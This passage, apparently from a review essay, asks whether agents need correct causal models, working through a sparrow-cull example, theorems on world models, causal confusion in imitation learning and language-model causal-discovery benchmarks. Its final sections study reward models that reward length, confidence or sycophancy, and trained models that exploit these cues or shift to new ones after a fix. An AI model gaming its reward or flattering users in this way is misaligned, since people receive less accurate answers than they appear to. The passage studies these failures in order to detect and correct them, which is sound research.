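Experiments on people have had mixed results. In a typical study that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, subjects see records of 120 patients. Of the 100 who took a medicine, 80 recovered, and of the 20 who did not take it, 16 recovered. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, yet the average subject concludes that the medicine works. In a similar experiment, Ng and colleagues (2026) found that participants kept believing in the medicine by assuming that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness. The grain agent made the same kind of assumption when it decided that 30 units of insects were normal.

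Ambuehl and Huang (2025) tested the dieter's dilemma. When they changed the set-up in a way that should, according to the theory, make subjects use the worthless action more often, subjects did so, but by much less than predicted. The subjects' beliefs also failed to match any single causal graph or mixture of graphs. Anyone who thinks the supplement works through the chemical should also think it has no effect once the chemical is fixed, but many subjects did not think this. Spiegler's theory therefore predicts the direction of people's errors better than their size.

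People are better at identifying the right causal model when they can intervene or have a specific claim to check. In one experiment, participants who could set variables themselves chose the correct three-variable graph from two options 87% of the time. In another, participants who watched 50 trials and chose among five graphs did no better than chance. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) gave subjects pairs of models and 18 charts of data to check them against. Three-fifths of the subjects consistently rejected the wrong models. Tripling the stakes, in some cases to $90, made no difference, which suggests that the other subjects lacked the ability rather than the motivation.

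Having the right data may not be enough to reveal an error. Hanna and colleagues (2014) ran trials with seaweed farmers who paid no attention to the size of the pods they planted, although size affected their yields. The farmers did not change what they did when they had access to the trial data, but only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationship.

### When retraining converges

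Even if the agent notices each error, incrementally refitting its model to the latest data can fail, because each refit changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the next batch of data. *Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears after the agent deploys a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining chooses each new θ to minimise the average loss on the data that the previous one produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

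ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the world, meaning that changing θ by one unit moves the data by at most ε. The loss has curvature of at least γ in θ, so each dataset has one best fit. Its slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the data or in θ. Every round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

In the grain example, suppose the agent publishes a forecast of insects each spring, equal to last year's count. Farmers kill two flocks of sparrows, plus k more for each unit the forecast is above ten, to make up for the grain they expect to lose. If θ is the forecast and b = 1, the actual number of insects is 12 + k(θ − 10). For squared error, γ and β are equal, and the sensitivity is k, so retraining should converge if k is below 1. With k = ½, a forecast of 10 leads to 12 units of insects, a forecast of 12 leads to 13, and the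 forecasts approach 14. With k = 1.5 and the same first forecast, insects rise to 12, 15, 19.5 and 26.25, and the farmers kill the last sparrow in the fifth season.

Convergence does not guarantee a good result. At the stable point for k = ½ the forecast is exactly right, but the farmers kill four flocks every year and harvest 56 tonnes instead of 60. A stable model is the best response to the data it generates, but the best model would also account for how its use changes those data. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Retraining therefore works well when the world reacts weakly to the model. The bound does not cover the agent that re-estimated its insects after the full cull, because its harvest is a straight-line function of the number of flocks, with no curvature. That agent stabilised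 after one round at 40 tonnes.

### Harm that arrives late

When harm is delayed, early evidence can favor the wrong model, as it did when the valley without sparrows had good harvests until the insects multiplied. With a delay of even one season, the first harvest after a full cull is 80 tonnes, as the agent predicted. If the agent is comparing b = 0 with a version of b = 1 that has no delay, the second harvest, of 40 tonnes, only cancels the evidence from the first. The agent needs a third harvest before the evidence favors b = 1, and by then it has had no sparrows for three seasons.

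Proceeding gradually helps less than one might expect. Suppose insects take three seasons to respond and the agent kills two flocks a season.

| Season | Flocks killed so far | Forecast | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 6 | 66 | 66 |
| 4 | 8 | 68 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 70 | 62 |
| 6 | 12 | 72 | 60 |
| 7 | 14 | 74 | 58 |

The first wrong forecast comes in the fourth season. Even if the agent stops at once, eight flocks are already gone, and insects keep multiplying until the harvest falls to 52 tonnes. An agent that compares harvests only with the original 60 tonnes sees no loss until the seventh season, when the harvest is on course for 46 tonnes. The harm still to come when the error appears depends on the speed of the cull multiplied by the delay, so limiting the speed is safe only if someone knows roughly how long the delay might be.

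### Traps and the price of exploring

Some errors become apparent only when it is too late for the agent to use what it has learned from them. In research on learning agents, a "trap" is a situation from which the agent can't recover. Many proofs that an agent will learn to act well assume that there are no traps.

Without that assumption, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result about agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment, whatever they believed at first. With probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the power to bring about the events it has not yet tried. The theorem assumes that the best achievable reward in the true world stays below the maximum.

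The proof uses worlds that match the true one until some untried event occurs and then give the maximum reward forever. No past observation can rule out such a world. An agent that must do well in all of them has to keep trying untried things, including those that would destroy it. In the village, it must at some point kill the last sparrow to check whether that brings endless bumper harvests. Dogmatic priors have the opposite effect, because an imagined punishment keeps the agent from ever exploring.

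An agent that explores less often is more likely to survive but less likely to correct its false beliefs. Suppose it explores in season t with probability 1/t, and one exploration in 20 is fatal. The expected number of explorations grows without limit, so the agent is certain to die eventually, though its chance of surviving a million seasons is about 50%. If it instead explores with probability 1/t² from the second season on, it may well survive forever, but it has a 50% chance of never exploring after the first season and so keeping whatever false beliefs it has about untried actions.

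So in a world with traps, no agent can be sure that it will both survive and correct every prior through its own exploration. This supports those who doubt that evidence alone is enough, but it does not show that the agent needs the correct model. An agent can remain wrong forever about actions it never takes, and the danger comes from irreversible actions that it is confident enough to take.

As a remedy, Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. The agent is meant only to approach the mentor's performance, not to perform optimally.

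Small, reversible trials are another answer. If the agent removes two flocks once and then waits for the insects to respond, birds from a neighbouring district can replace the missing flocks. It could also test a full cull without killing anything, by covering a few fields with nets that keep out birds but let insects through, and take the nets down if the crop suffers. But insects would drift in from neighbouring fields where birds still eat them, unlike in a county without sparrows, so the trial might understate the damage.

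A simulation is even easier to reset, and an agent can ruin a simulated village thousands of times without losing any real grain. But if the programmers believe that b = 0, the simulated village will harvest 80 tonnes every time. A simulation can reveal unexpected consequences of the mechanisms its programmers included, but not a mechanism they left out. To find a missing mechanism, someone has to look at a real case, which can be an old one such as Prussia's.

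## Second point of dispute: how much of the model has to be right

A planner who hears what happened in Prussia learns that killing sparrows can bring on pests. The planner still doesn't know how much grain a flock eats, how many insects it prevents, or what else keeps insects down. Those who want the correct model first say the planner should find these things out before deciding. Others reply that the planner already knows almost enough to decide.

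### Marschak's maxim

Suppose each flock eats g tonnes of grain and prevents b units of insects, each of which would destroy d tonnes. Removing a flock changes the harvest by g − bd tonnes. In the true grain model g = 1, b = 1 and d = 2, so the change is −1. It would also be −1 if sparrows ate no grain and each flock prevented half a unit of insects. An agent that must kill all the sparrows or none needs only the sign of g − bd, which it can learn from a trial cull without knowing g, b and d individually.

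The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out in the 1950s that a decision often depends on one combination of parameters, which may be much easier to learn than the parameters themselves. Economists now call such combinations sufficient statistics. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) describes how a central bank could use them. The bank starts with a forecast of what will happen under its current policy, adds the measured effects of past policy surprises, and chooses the mix of changes with the best predicted result. This gives the same answer as a full model of the economy only if the bank can combine the changes it has measured into any path of interest rates it might want.

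The method works for policies close to those already tried. Suppose farmers switch to a resistant grain that cuts d from 2 to 0.5. If g = 1 and b = 1, removing a flock now gains half a tonne. If g = 0 and b = 0.5, it still loses a quarter of a tonne. Both pairs of values predicted the same result in every earlier trial, but they now favor opposite policies, so the agent has to run a new trial or know g and b separately.

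Policy can also change the combination that policymakers rely on. The Phillips curve relates inflation to slack in the economy, such as unemployment. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* describes McLeay and Tenreyro's argument that the curve's estimated slope flattened because central banks became better at stabilising inflation. An analyst can check whether a relationship held through past policy changes, but can only conjecture whether it will hold through the next one.

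### Coarse models that are exactly right

A causal abstraction is a coarse model that summarises a more detailed one. It is exact for a given intervention if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model.

Suppose the village has ten flocks of tree sparrows and ten flocks of house sparrows. Each tree sparrow flock prevents 1.5 units of insects, each house sparrow flock prevents 0.5, and every flock eats a tonne of grain. The coarse model just counts flocks and assumes each prevents one unit.

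| Action | Harvest in the coarse model | Harvest in the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one flock of each kind | 58 | 58 |
| Kill every sparrow | 40 | 40 |
| Remove two flocks of tree sparrows | 58 | 56 |
| Remove two flocks of house sparrows | 58 | 60 |

The coarse model is exact for any cull that takes equal numbers of both species, including a total cull, so planners deciding whether to kill every sparrow can safely ignore the difference between species. The model goes wrong when a cull targets only one species, such as house sparrows, because "remove two flocks" then covers several actions with different effects.

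### What robustness requires

The more situations an agent has to handle, the more it has to know. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that does well in a large enough range of situations must have learned a causal model of everything that affects its score.

In this setting, the agent sees some of the variables in a causal graph and makes one decision. Its utility, or score, is a known function of the decision and some of the variables. The decision must not affect any variable the utility depends on, just as a doctor's diagnosis does not change which disease the patient has. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.

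Someone then changes the environment. The allowed changes, called shifts, include fixing a variable, adding a constant to it, or swapping its values if it has only two, as long as the change does not depend on any other variable. A random choice among these changes also counts as a shift. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot practise under it. Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about this setting.

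1. If the agent decides optimally under every shift, then in almost all environments its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility.
2. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its policies determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it has no false ones.
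3. An agent with the exact model can find the best policy for every shift, and for any utility that depends on variables in the model. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows only in proportion to the errors.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof of the first theorem is also a method for extracting the model. For example, a grain merchant decides before the harvest whether to stock up. Stocking up earns four silver coins if there is a plague of insects and loses one if there isn't. The merchant's choice does not affect the insects.

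An observer now offers a lottery. With probability q, someone will kill every sparrow. Otherwise, someone will spray the fields so thoroughly that no plague can occur. If p is the probability of a plague once the sparrows are gone, the expected gain from stocking up is

q(4p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 5pq − 1.

A merchant who chooses optimally therefore stocks up when q is above 1/(5p). The observer tries many values of q, sees the choice change at q = 0.25, and works out that p = 0.8.

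The observer repeats the exercise with a lottery in which someone protects the sparrows instead of killing them. The choice now changes at q = 0.5, so the probability of a plague is 0.4, compared with 0.8 when the sparrows are killed. Sparrows therefore affect plagues. In a third lottery, the alternative to spraying is to leave the village alone, and the choice changes at q = 0.4, so plagues occur naturally half the time. If nothing else affects both sparrows and insects, sparrows must be absent in a quarter of years, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The observer has recovered the causal arrow from sparrows to plagues, its strength and the frequency of sparrows without counting any birds or insects. The general proof works in the same way, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and working back to their causes.

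The observer learns less from a merchant who sometimes accepts a small loss. If regret can be as high as 0.1 coins, the merchant's choice in the first lottery may switch anywhere between q = 0.225 and q = 0.275, which gives estimates of p from 0.73 to 0.89. The estimates from the second lottery run from 0.36 to 0.44, so the observer can still detect the arrow. If protecting the sparrows lowered the risk only from 0.80 to 0.78, the ranges would overlap, and the merchant could do almost as well without knowing that sparrows matter.

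Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and the agent made a yes-or-no decision. Even when the agents had fairly high regret, the method identified the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing. This is an easy test, since only the direction of one arrow in the graph was unknown.

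### Having a model and needing it first

The first two theorems describe an agent that is already robust, so they do not show that it had the right model before it began. The merchant may have started with absurd beliefs and improved over decades of trading, or may have copied a successful parent. The theorems show that the merchant's policies contain the same information as a causal model, but not how the merchant got that information or whether it takes the form of a graph.

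They do show that a robust agent must learn the causal structure. If the agent's data and assumptions leave two causal graphs possible, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every shift. An agent with only the ordinary grain records, for example, could not tell whether killing the sparrows would bring more insects. This supports the model-first view more strongly than Manheim's premises do, because it applies however clever the agent is.

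But the conclusion depends on how many shifts the agent must handle. The theorems cover interventions on every variable in the environment, while the planners in 1958 had to predict the effects of only one intervention. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model.

The third theorem shows that approximate knowledge is enough when errors are small. A merchant who thinks p is 0.78 when it is really 0.80 chooses wrongly only if q is between 0.25 and about 0.256, and then loses less than 0.03 coins on average. But this guarantee doesn't cover a model that is missing an arrow with a strong effect. If a total cull always leads to a plague and the agent thinks it never does, the agent's probability is wrong by 1, the largest possible error.

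Richens and Everitt expect the first two theorems to extend to decisions that affect the environment. The words "almost all" exclude some finely balanced environments. For example, if rainfall changes how much harvests vary but not their average, an agent that cares only about the average will make the same choices whether or not it knows about rainfall.

### Agents that change their environment

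Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for agents whose actions do affect the environment. The agent can see the whole state of the environment and must achieve goals with up to n steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. An observer can work out P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

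√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer does this by making the agent choose between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might repeat an action many times, with one goal being to see the result at most k times and the other to see it more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice shows roughly how likely it thinks the result is.

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.011 for goals with 5,001 steps. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error with 51 steps can be nearly seven times P, so the agent may achieve its goals while treating a rare disaster as impossible. If an agent pursues only immediate results, the observer cannot put useful limits on the probabilities, even if the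 agent is optimal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover irreversible mistakes. In the village, this assumption would mean that the agent could always bring back the sparrows.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes less about the agent, which may choose randomly between actions and needs low regret only on average across a set of tests. An observer can still recover approximate probabilities for the results of the agent's actions. Nayebi also proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment must remember enough to distinguish histories with different implications for the future, when the tests depend on that difference.

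Good performance does not require every kind of causal knowledge. Nayebi shows that an agent can know the effects of its actions exactly without being able to answer counterfactual questions. For example, it might know how often harvests fail with and without a cull, but not whether a particular village that culled and lost its harvest would have had a good one without the cull. Nayebi also stresses that an agent need not learn distinctions it is never tested on.

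### How many bits one goal requires

An agent with a single goal needs much less information. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. To represent complete ignorance at the start, they assume every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The policy picks one action for each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies.

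Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. With n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal leaves only 1/mⁿ of those environments, so it provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that is a non-constant function of the state, whether the agent maximises reward over a finite period, discounted reward, or long-run average reward.

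Suppose the state of the village is its number of flocks, from 0 to 20, and each season the agent either culls or doesn't. An optimal policy is then a list of 21 yes-or-no answers, one for each possible number of flocks, which amounts to 21 bits. A full description of how the number of flocks changes would require 840 separate probabilities. Farmers could pass the list down as a custom without knowing why it works.

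The list would be of little use for a new goal. If the village wanted to maximise birds instead of grain, the farmers would have to learn a new list, whereas someone who knew the 840 probabilities could work one out.

### The good regulator theorem

People often cite an older theorem as proof that good control requires a model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it minimises the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

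The theorem is narrower than its title. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that the simplest of the optimal regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system. In this setting, that means its response is a function of the system's state, though several states may get the same response. This is because, if an optimal regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, those responses must lead to the same outcome, so a simpler regulator could use just one of them every time.

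*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that this proves only that some good regulators are models. Richens and Everitt add that the function may be trivial. A village that always spares its sparrows responds the same way to every state, and this constant rule would count as a model if it were optimal. "Good" is also misleading, because here it refers to how predictable the outcome is. A village that kills every sparrow and harvests exactly 40 tonnes each year would count as a good regulator.

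Later writers have made similar criticisms. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "goodness" loosely and did not clearly prove what their title claims. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* gives a replacement theorem that does apply to every good regulator. Whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the model is part of the observer's interpretation and may still be trivial, so the theorem gives little support to the claim that an agent needs an accurate causal model before it acts. Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem, but their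 proof requires the large family of shifts.

### Keeping a surrogate reliable through feedback

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, meaning that an agent can keep looking at what happens instead of predicting it. James Watt's steam engine governor works this way. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the weights drop and the valve opens. The governor matches the supply of steam to the demand without any record of what the engine is driving or why the load has changed.

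*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, applies the idea to surrogates, which are measures that stand in for what people want. It argues that analysts should ask whether each improvement in the surrogate still produces a matching improvement in the target, instead of asking, as they often do, whether the two are correlated. Optimising the surrogate stops being useful when the improvements no longer match, even if the surrogate and target remain correlated.

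Suppose the village uses the grain it saves from sparrows as a surrogate for the harvest. Insects stay at 10 units while at least 12 flocks remain, and rise by one unit for each flock below 12. The agent removes two flocks a season.

| Flocks removed | Grain saved from sparrows | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 62 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 6 | 6 | 66 |
| 8 | 8 | 68 |
| 10 | 10 | 66 |

Over these six harvests, the correlation between the surrogate and the harvest is still 0.91, so an agent that relied on it would keep culling. But the last cull reduced the harvest by two tonnes, while the surrogate rose by two. An agent that compared these latest changes would stop, even if it still believed that sparrows have no effect on insects.

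The agent has to measure the harvest as well as the surrogate, and the harvest has to respond quickly. If insects take three seasons to multiply, the two measures keep matching while the agent removes too many birds. An engineer designing a governor also needs some causal knowledge, namely which way the valve changes the engine's speed and roughly by how much. If the engineer connects the valve the wrong way round, it opens as the engine speeds up. If the valve responds too strongly, the engine may keep swinging between too fast and too slow.

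## What trained AI systems show about learning and repairing causal beliefs

Trained AI systems usually learn their causal beliefs, right or wrong, from examples, trial and error, or text, rather than from a causal graph supplied by engineers. Researchers can therefore watch a system acquire a wrong belief, then test whether they can repair it without supplying the correct model.

### The brake light

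In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from video showing the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the system may learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road it then never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. Researchers now call this problem causal confusion.

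Engineers usually test a trained driving system on recordings held back from training. This doesn't reveal the fault, because the expert was driving in those recordings too, so the light and the braking still go together. The correlation breaks down when the system's own actions start to determine the light. Giving a system more information can therefore make it perform worse. In one driving simulator, a system given the car's recent path predicted the held-back recordings better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the system's input.

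Their repair treats each input as a possible cause of the expert's actions.

1. Give every input an on-off switch. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ settings, and each is a hypothesis about which inputs matter.
2. Train one network to copy the expert under random settings, so that it can act on any of the hypotheses.
3. Choose a setting, let the network play a whole game, and record the score.
4. Estimate by linear regression how much each switch adds to the score, favour the settings that look best, and repeat.

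In the two simplest tasks, this method found the correct inputs after some tens of games. Pong had 30 inputs, and so roughly a billion hypotheses about which were causes, yet the repaired system played as well as one that had never seen the misleading cue. Nobody had to specify which inputs were causes, but the method required a score and a setting where losing many games did no harm. The inputs also had to be separate. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled them so that each carried part of the misleading cue, the repair worked less well.

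A simpler repair is possible if someone already knows which cue is misleading. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with systems that learn to repeat the previous action, and its method works from recordings alone. But according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or the burdensome remedy of asking the expert repeatedly, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case transfers to another. The problem persists in recent robots, some of which tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

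### The dog and the barometer

A system that learns by trial and error can still make this kind of mistake, even though it can experiment. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) shows this with a toy problem in which a dog wants to go for a walk. Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and −8 in rain, while going out with a coat earns 4 in rain and −8 in sunshine. The dog cannot see the air pressure, which determines the weather, but it can see a barometer. It can also wait or press a button that sets the barometer to high, and either action loses the dog one point.

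The barometer shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time, and the pressure predicts the weather correctly 90% of the time. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sunshine is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and going out without a coat is worth 5.1 points on average. After the dog presses the button, the chance of sunshine is 50%, and going out without a coat is worth 0 points on average. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

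Ashton trained two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C learns on-policy, meaning it improves its current strategy using that strategy's results. It learned to wait every time and averaged 4.15 points. DQN learns off-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the best strategy from experience gathered while following others. It learned to press the button every time and averaged 2.05 points.

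Ashton's tentative explanation is that DQN stores its experiences in a memory and learns from random samples of them. The memory records that the barometer was high but not whether the dog had just pressed the button, so good walks after genuine readings make pressing the button look worthwhile. A2C learns only from the results of its current strategy, so if that strategy is to press the button, the wet walks that follow count against it. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, and Ashton did not test the explanation separately. When the dog could see the pressure itself, DQN also learned to wait.

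Ashton suggests that letting the dog see its previous actions might solve the problem. Those actions would show it whether the barometer still reflects the pressure. The same information harmed the imitators by letting them predict the expert without looking at the road. An engineer deciding whether to include it needs to know something about the causal structure, though not the whole graph.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

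Language models learn mostly from text that others wrote, and observation alone generally cannot reveal what an intervention would do. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that a passive learner can still learn a strategy for experimenting, such as changing each variable in turn and then acting on the results. It cannot work out the structure of a new system without intervening, but if it can intervene later, its own experiments will supply the missing information. The limits of observation therefore do not imply, as some researchers concluded, that language models can only repeat causal claims they have read. Text also contains reports of experiments, whose results are still experimental data when someone else reads them.

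They tested the argument with an agent trained only to imitate recordings of an expert. The expert experimented on systems of five variables, A to E, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training data, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. In the test, D was an important cause of E, and the agent still discovered this by experiment and scored close to the maximum. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could also extend an experimental strategy to a new kind of feature after four examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

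An agent that had read about many trial culls might similarly learn to try a small cull before a large one, even if it had never read about sparrows. But the systems studied were small and had no feedback, and their training data came from a competent experimenter.

Later work has given the argument mixed support. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned to infer causes from statements about correlations did well on familiar problems but failed when only the variables' labels changed. *CauSight* (2025) found that a model trained to imitate causal reasoning about images could reproduce the reasoning it had seen but struggled to generalise, so its developers added learning by trial and error. In contrast, all the agents in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) solved the standard versions of a classic test every time. In this test, an agent puts objects on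 a machine to find out which ones make it light up, and whether one is enough or several are needed together. This result may not reflect passive learning alone, though, because most current models also learn by trial and error after learning from text.

### What language models do now

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent broad test of experimental skill. It gave 13 models a budget to spend on observations and experiments in simulated systems. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome and the size of each effect. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not rely on what they had read. The surest way to find a direct cause and measure its effect is a controlled experiment, which changes one variable and holds the others fixed.

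The better models now do this without being told to. The table shows results for systems with curved effects. The error is the typical gap between the estimated and true effect curves, relative to the size of the settings tested.

| Model | Controlled experiments per system | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 0.051 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | 0.055 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 0.074 |
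| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus, with a written strategy | 7 | 0.162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.503 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a written strategy | 9 | 0.246 |

A few lines of instructions got the weaker models to run controlled experiments but did not make them as accurate as the stronger ones. The same was true for systems with linear effects, where GPT-6 Astra named exactly the right causes every time, while three weaker models that followed a written procedure did so 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

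Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors on straight-line systems to poor experimental design. But most of the errors came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used for many of their extra tests, and the figure ignores what agents could have learned from observations. In 80% of the episodes that Liu and colleagues could recheck, the agent had already collected enough observations to identify the causes by ordinary statistical adjustment but had not done the calculation. On five systems, a short script that did this calculation was right at least 98% of the time, while six language models together were right in 16 of 48 attempts. Giving an agent basic statistical tools helped about as much as giving it 125 times the budget.

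Such adjustment works only because these systems have no hidden variables. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when some variables are hidden. Its agents design drones but see damage reports only from drones that survive. In one scenario, a working antenna reveals a drone's position, so most survivors have broken antennas. An agent looking at the survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drones easier to find. The best of 30 agents, using Claude Opus 4.5, got 68% of its drones home, while the best possible designs would save 78 to 85%. The agent's report earned any credit for causal reasoning in only 5 to 7% of sessions. These models are older than the best ones in the table, so the scores are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of the limits of current models.

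An agent can also make good predictions with a bad causal graph. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies one crystal and then predicts the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same equations. With observations alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could also experiment, the graph score rose to 0.80 and accuracy fell to 80%. This prediction requires only the equation for frequency, so an agent can get most of the other arrows in the graph wrong and still succeed. It would need those arrows to predict the effect of changing one of the crystal's other properties.

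Many of the failures came from stopping too soon. Agents used only about half of the experiments available to them, and when they failed, their final hypotheses often contradicted data they had already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against its collected data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. Gelman and Shalizi recommend this kind of check.

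### Removing one misleading cue at a time

The largest practical test of piecemeal repair has been on reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers to score a language model's answers, and the language model is then trained to get high scores. People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. It may also learn to reward confidence or agreement with the user. Developers have usually tried to correct these biases one by one.

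*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that caused new problems. The researchers trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its average answer shortened as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions also fell, from 56% to 41%, while its expressed confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty did not lower accuracy or raise confidence. A multiple-choice test showed no change, so a developer who relied on it would have thought that the repair had worked.

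Suppose, for example, that a reward model adds a point for every ten words and takes off half a point for any expression of doubt. A ten-word warning that the answer may be wrong then gains half a point, so the language model keeps it. If someone removes the length bonus, the same warning loses half a point, and the language model learns to leave it out. The length bonus had been hiding the effect of the penalty for doubt. The grain agent had a similar problem when it learned that sparrows eat grain but not that they eat insects.

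The standard check cannot detect this. A typical repair takes a fixed set of answers, estimates how strongly the score depends on length, and subtracts that part:

new score = old score − g × length,

where g is the estimated coefficient. On the same answers, the new score has no remaining linear dependence on length, so the repair passes by construction. But the language model then trains on the new score and writes different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that identical results on the fixed set are compatible with a real improvement, a shift to another misleading cue, or a correction that goes too far. This remains true even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. To tell these outcomes apart, someone has to look at the answers the language model gives after training, and measure their quality and the other cues. None of the 30 published repairs they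 surveyed had reported enough to do so.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports a comparable gap. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. The comparison is loose because the paper concerns the model's behavior, not its causal beliefs.

### Working on many cues at once

Newer methods try to teach a reward model what should matter, so that developers don't have to remove every cue that shouldn't. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should determine the score from those that merely correlate with it. In one of its tests, sycophantic opening words lowered an ordinary reward model's performance by 11.4 points on familiar kinds of problem and 5.8 on unfamiliar ones, and the new model lost much less. In *Robust Reward Modeling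 for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network to infer from an answer what the user wanted. An answer that would suit any question gives this network little information about that, however long or flattering it is. The network picked the shorter and less sycophantic answer 87.7% of the time. When they used the improved reward model to choose among several answers, it chose shorter ones, which also won more comparisons that controlled for length.

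The bias towards agreeing with the user has been hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they could answer correctly on their own. All five still tended to favour an answer because the user had suggested it, although the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest. Simple linear corrections like the subtraction above do not work well here, because the model represents agreement along the same direction as the score itself.

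Another option is to build the reward from criteria that people can read. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a weighted combination of rubric items. When the researchers fitted the weights to an AI model's preferences, sycophancy got a positive weight, even though the written principles that guided those preferences discourage it. Because sycophancy was a named item, they could see the mistake and force its weight to be zero or negative. Penalising sycophancy then made the trained model less sensitive to the user's stated opinions. The researchers had to know that flattery should not count in an answer's favour, but they did not need a correct model of everything that makes an answer good.
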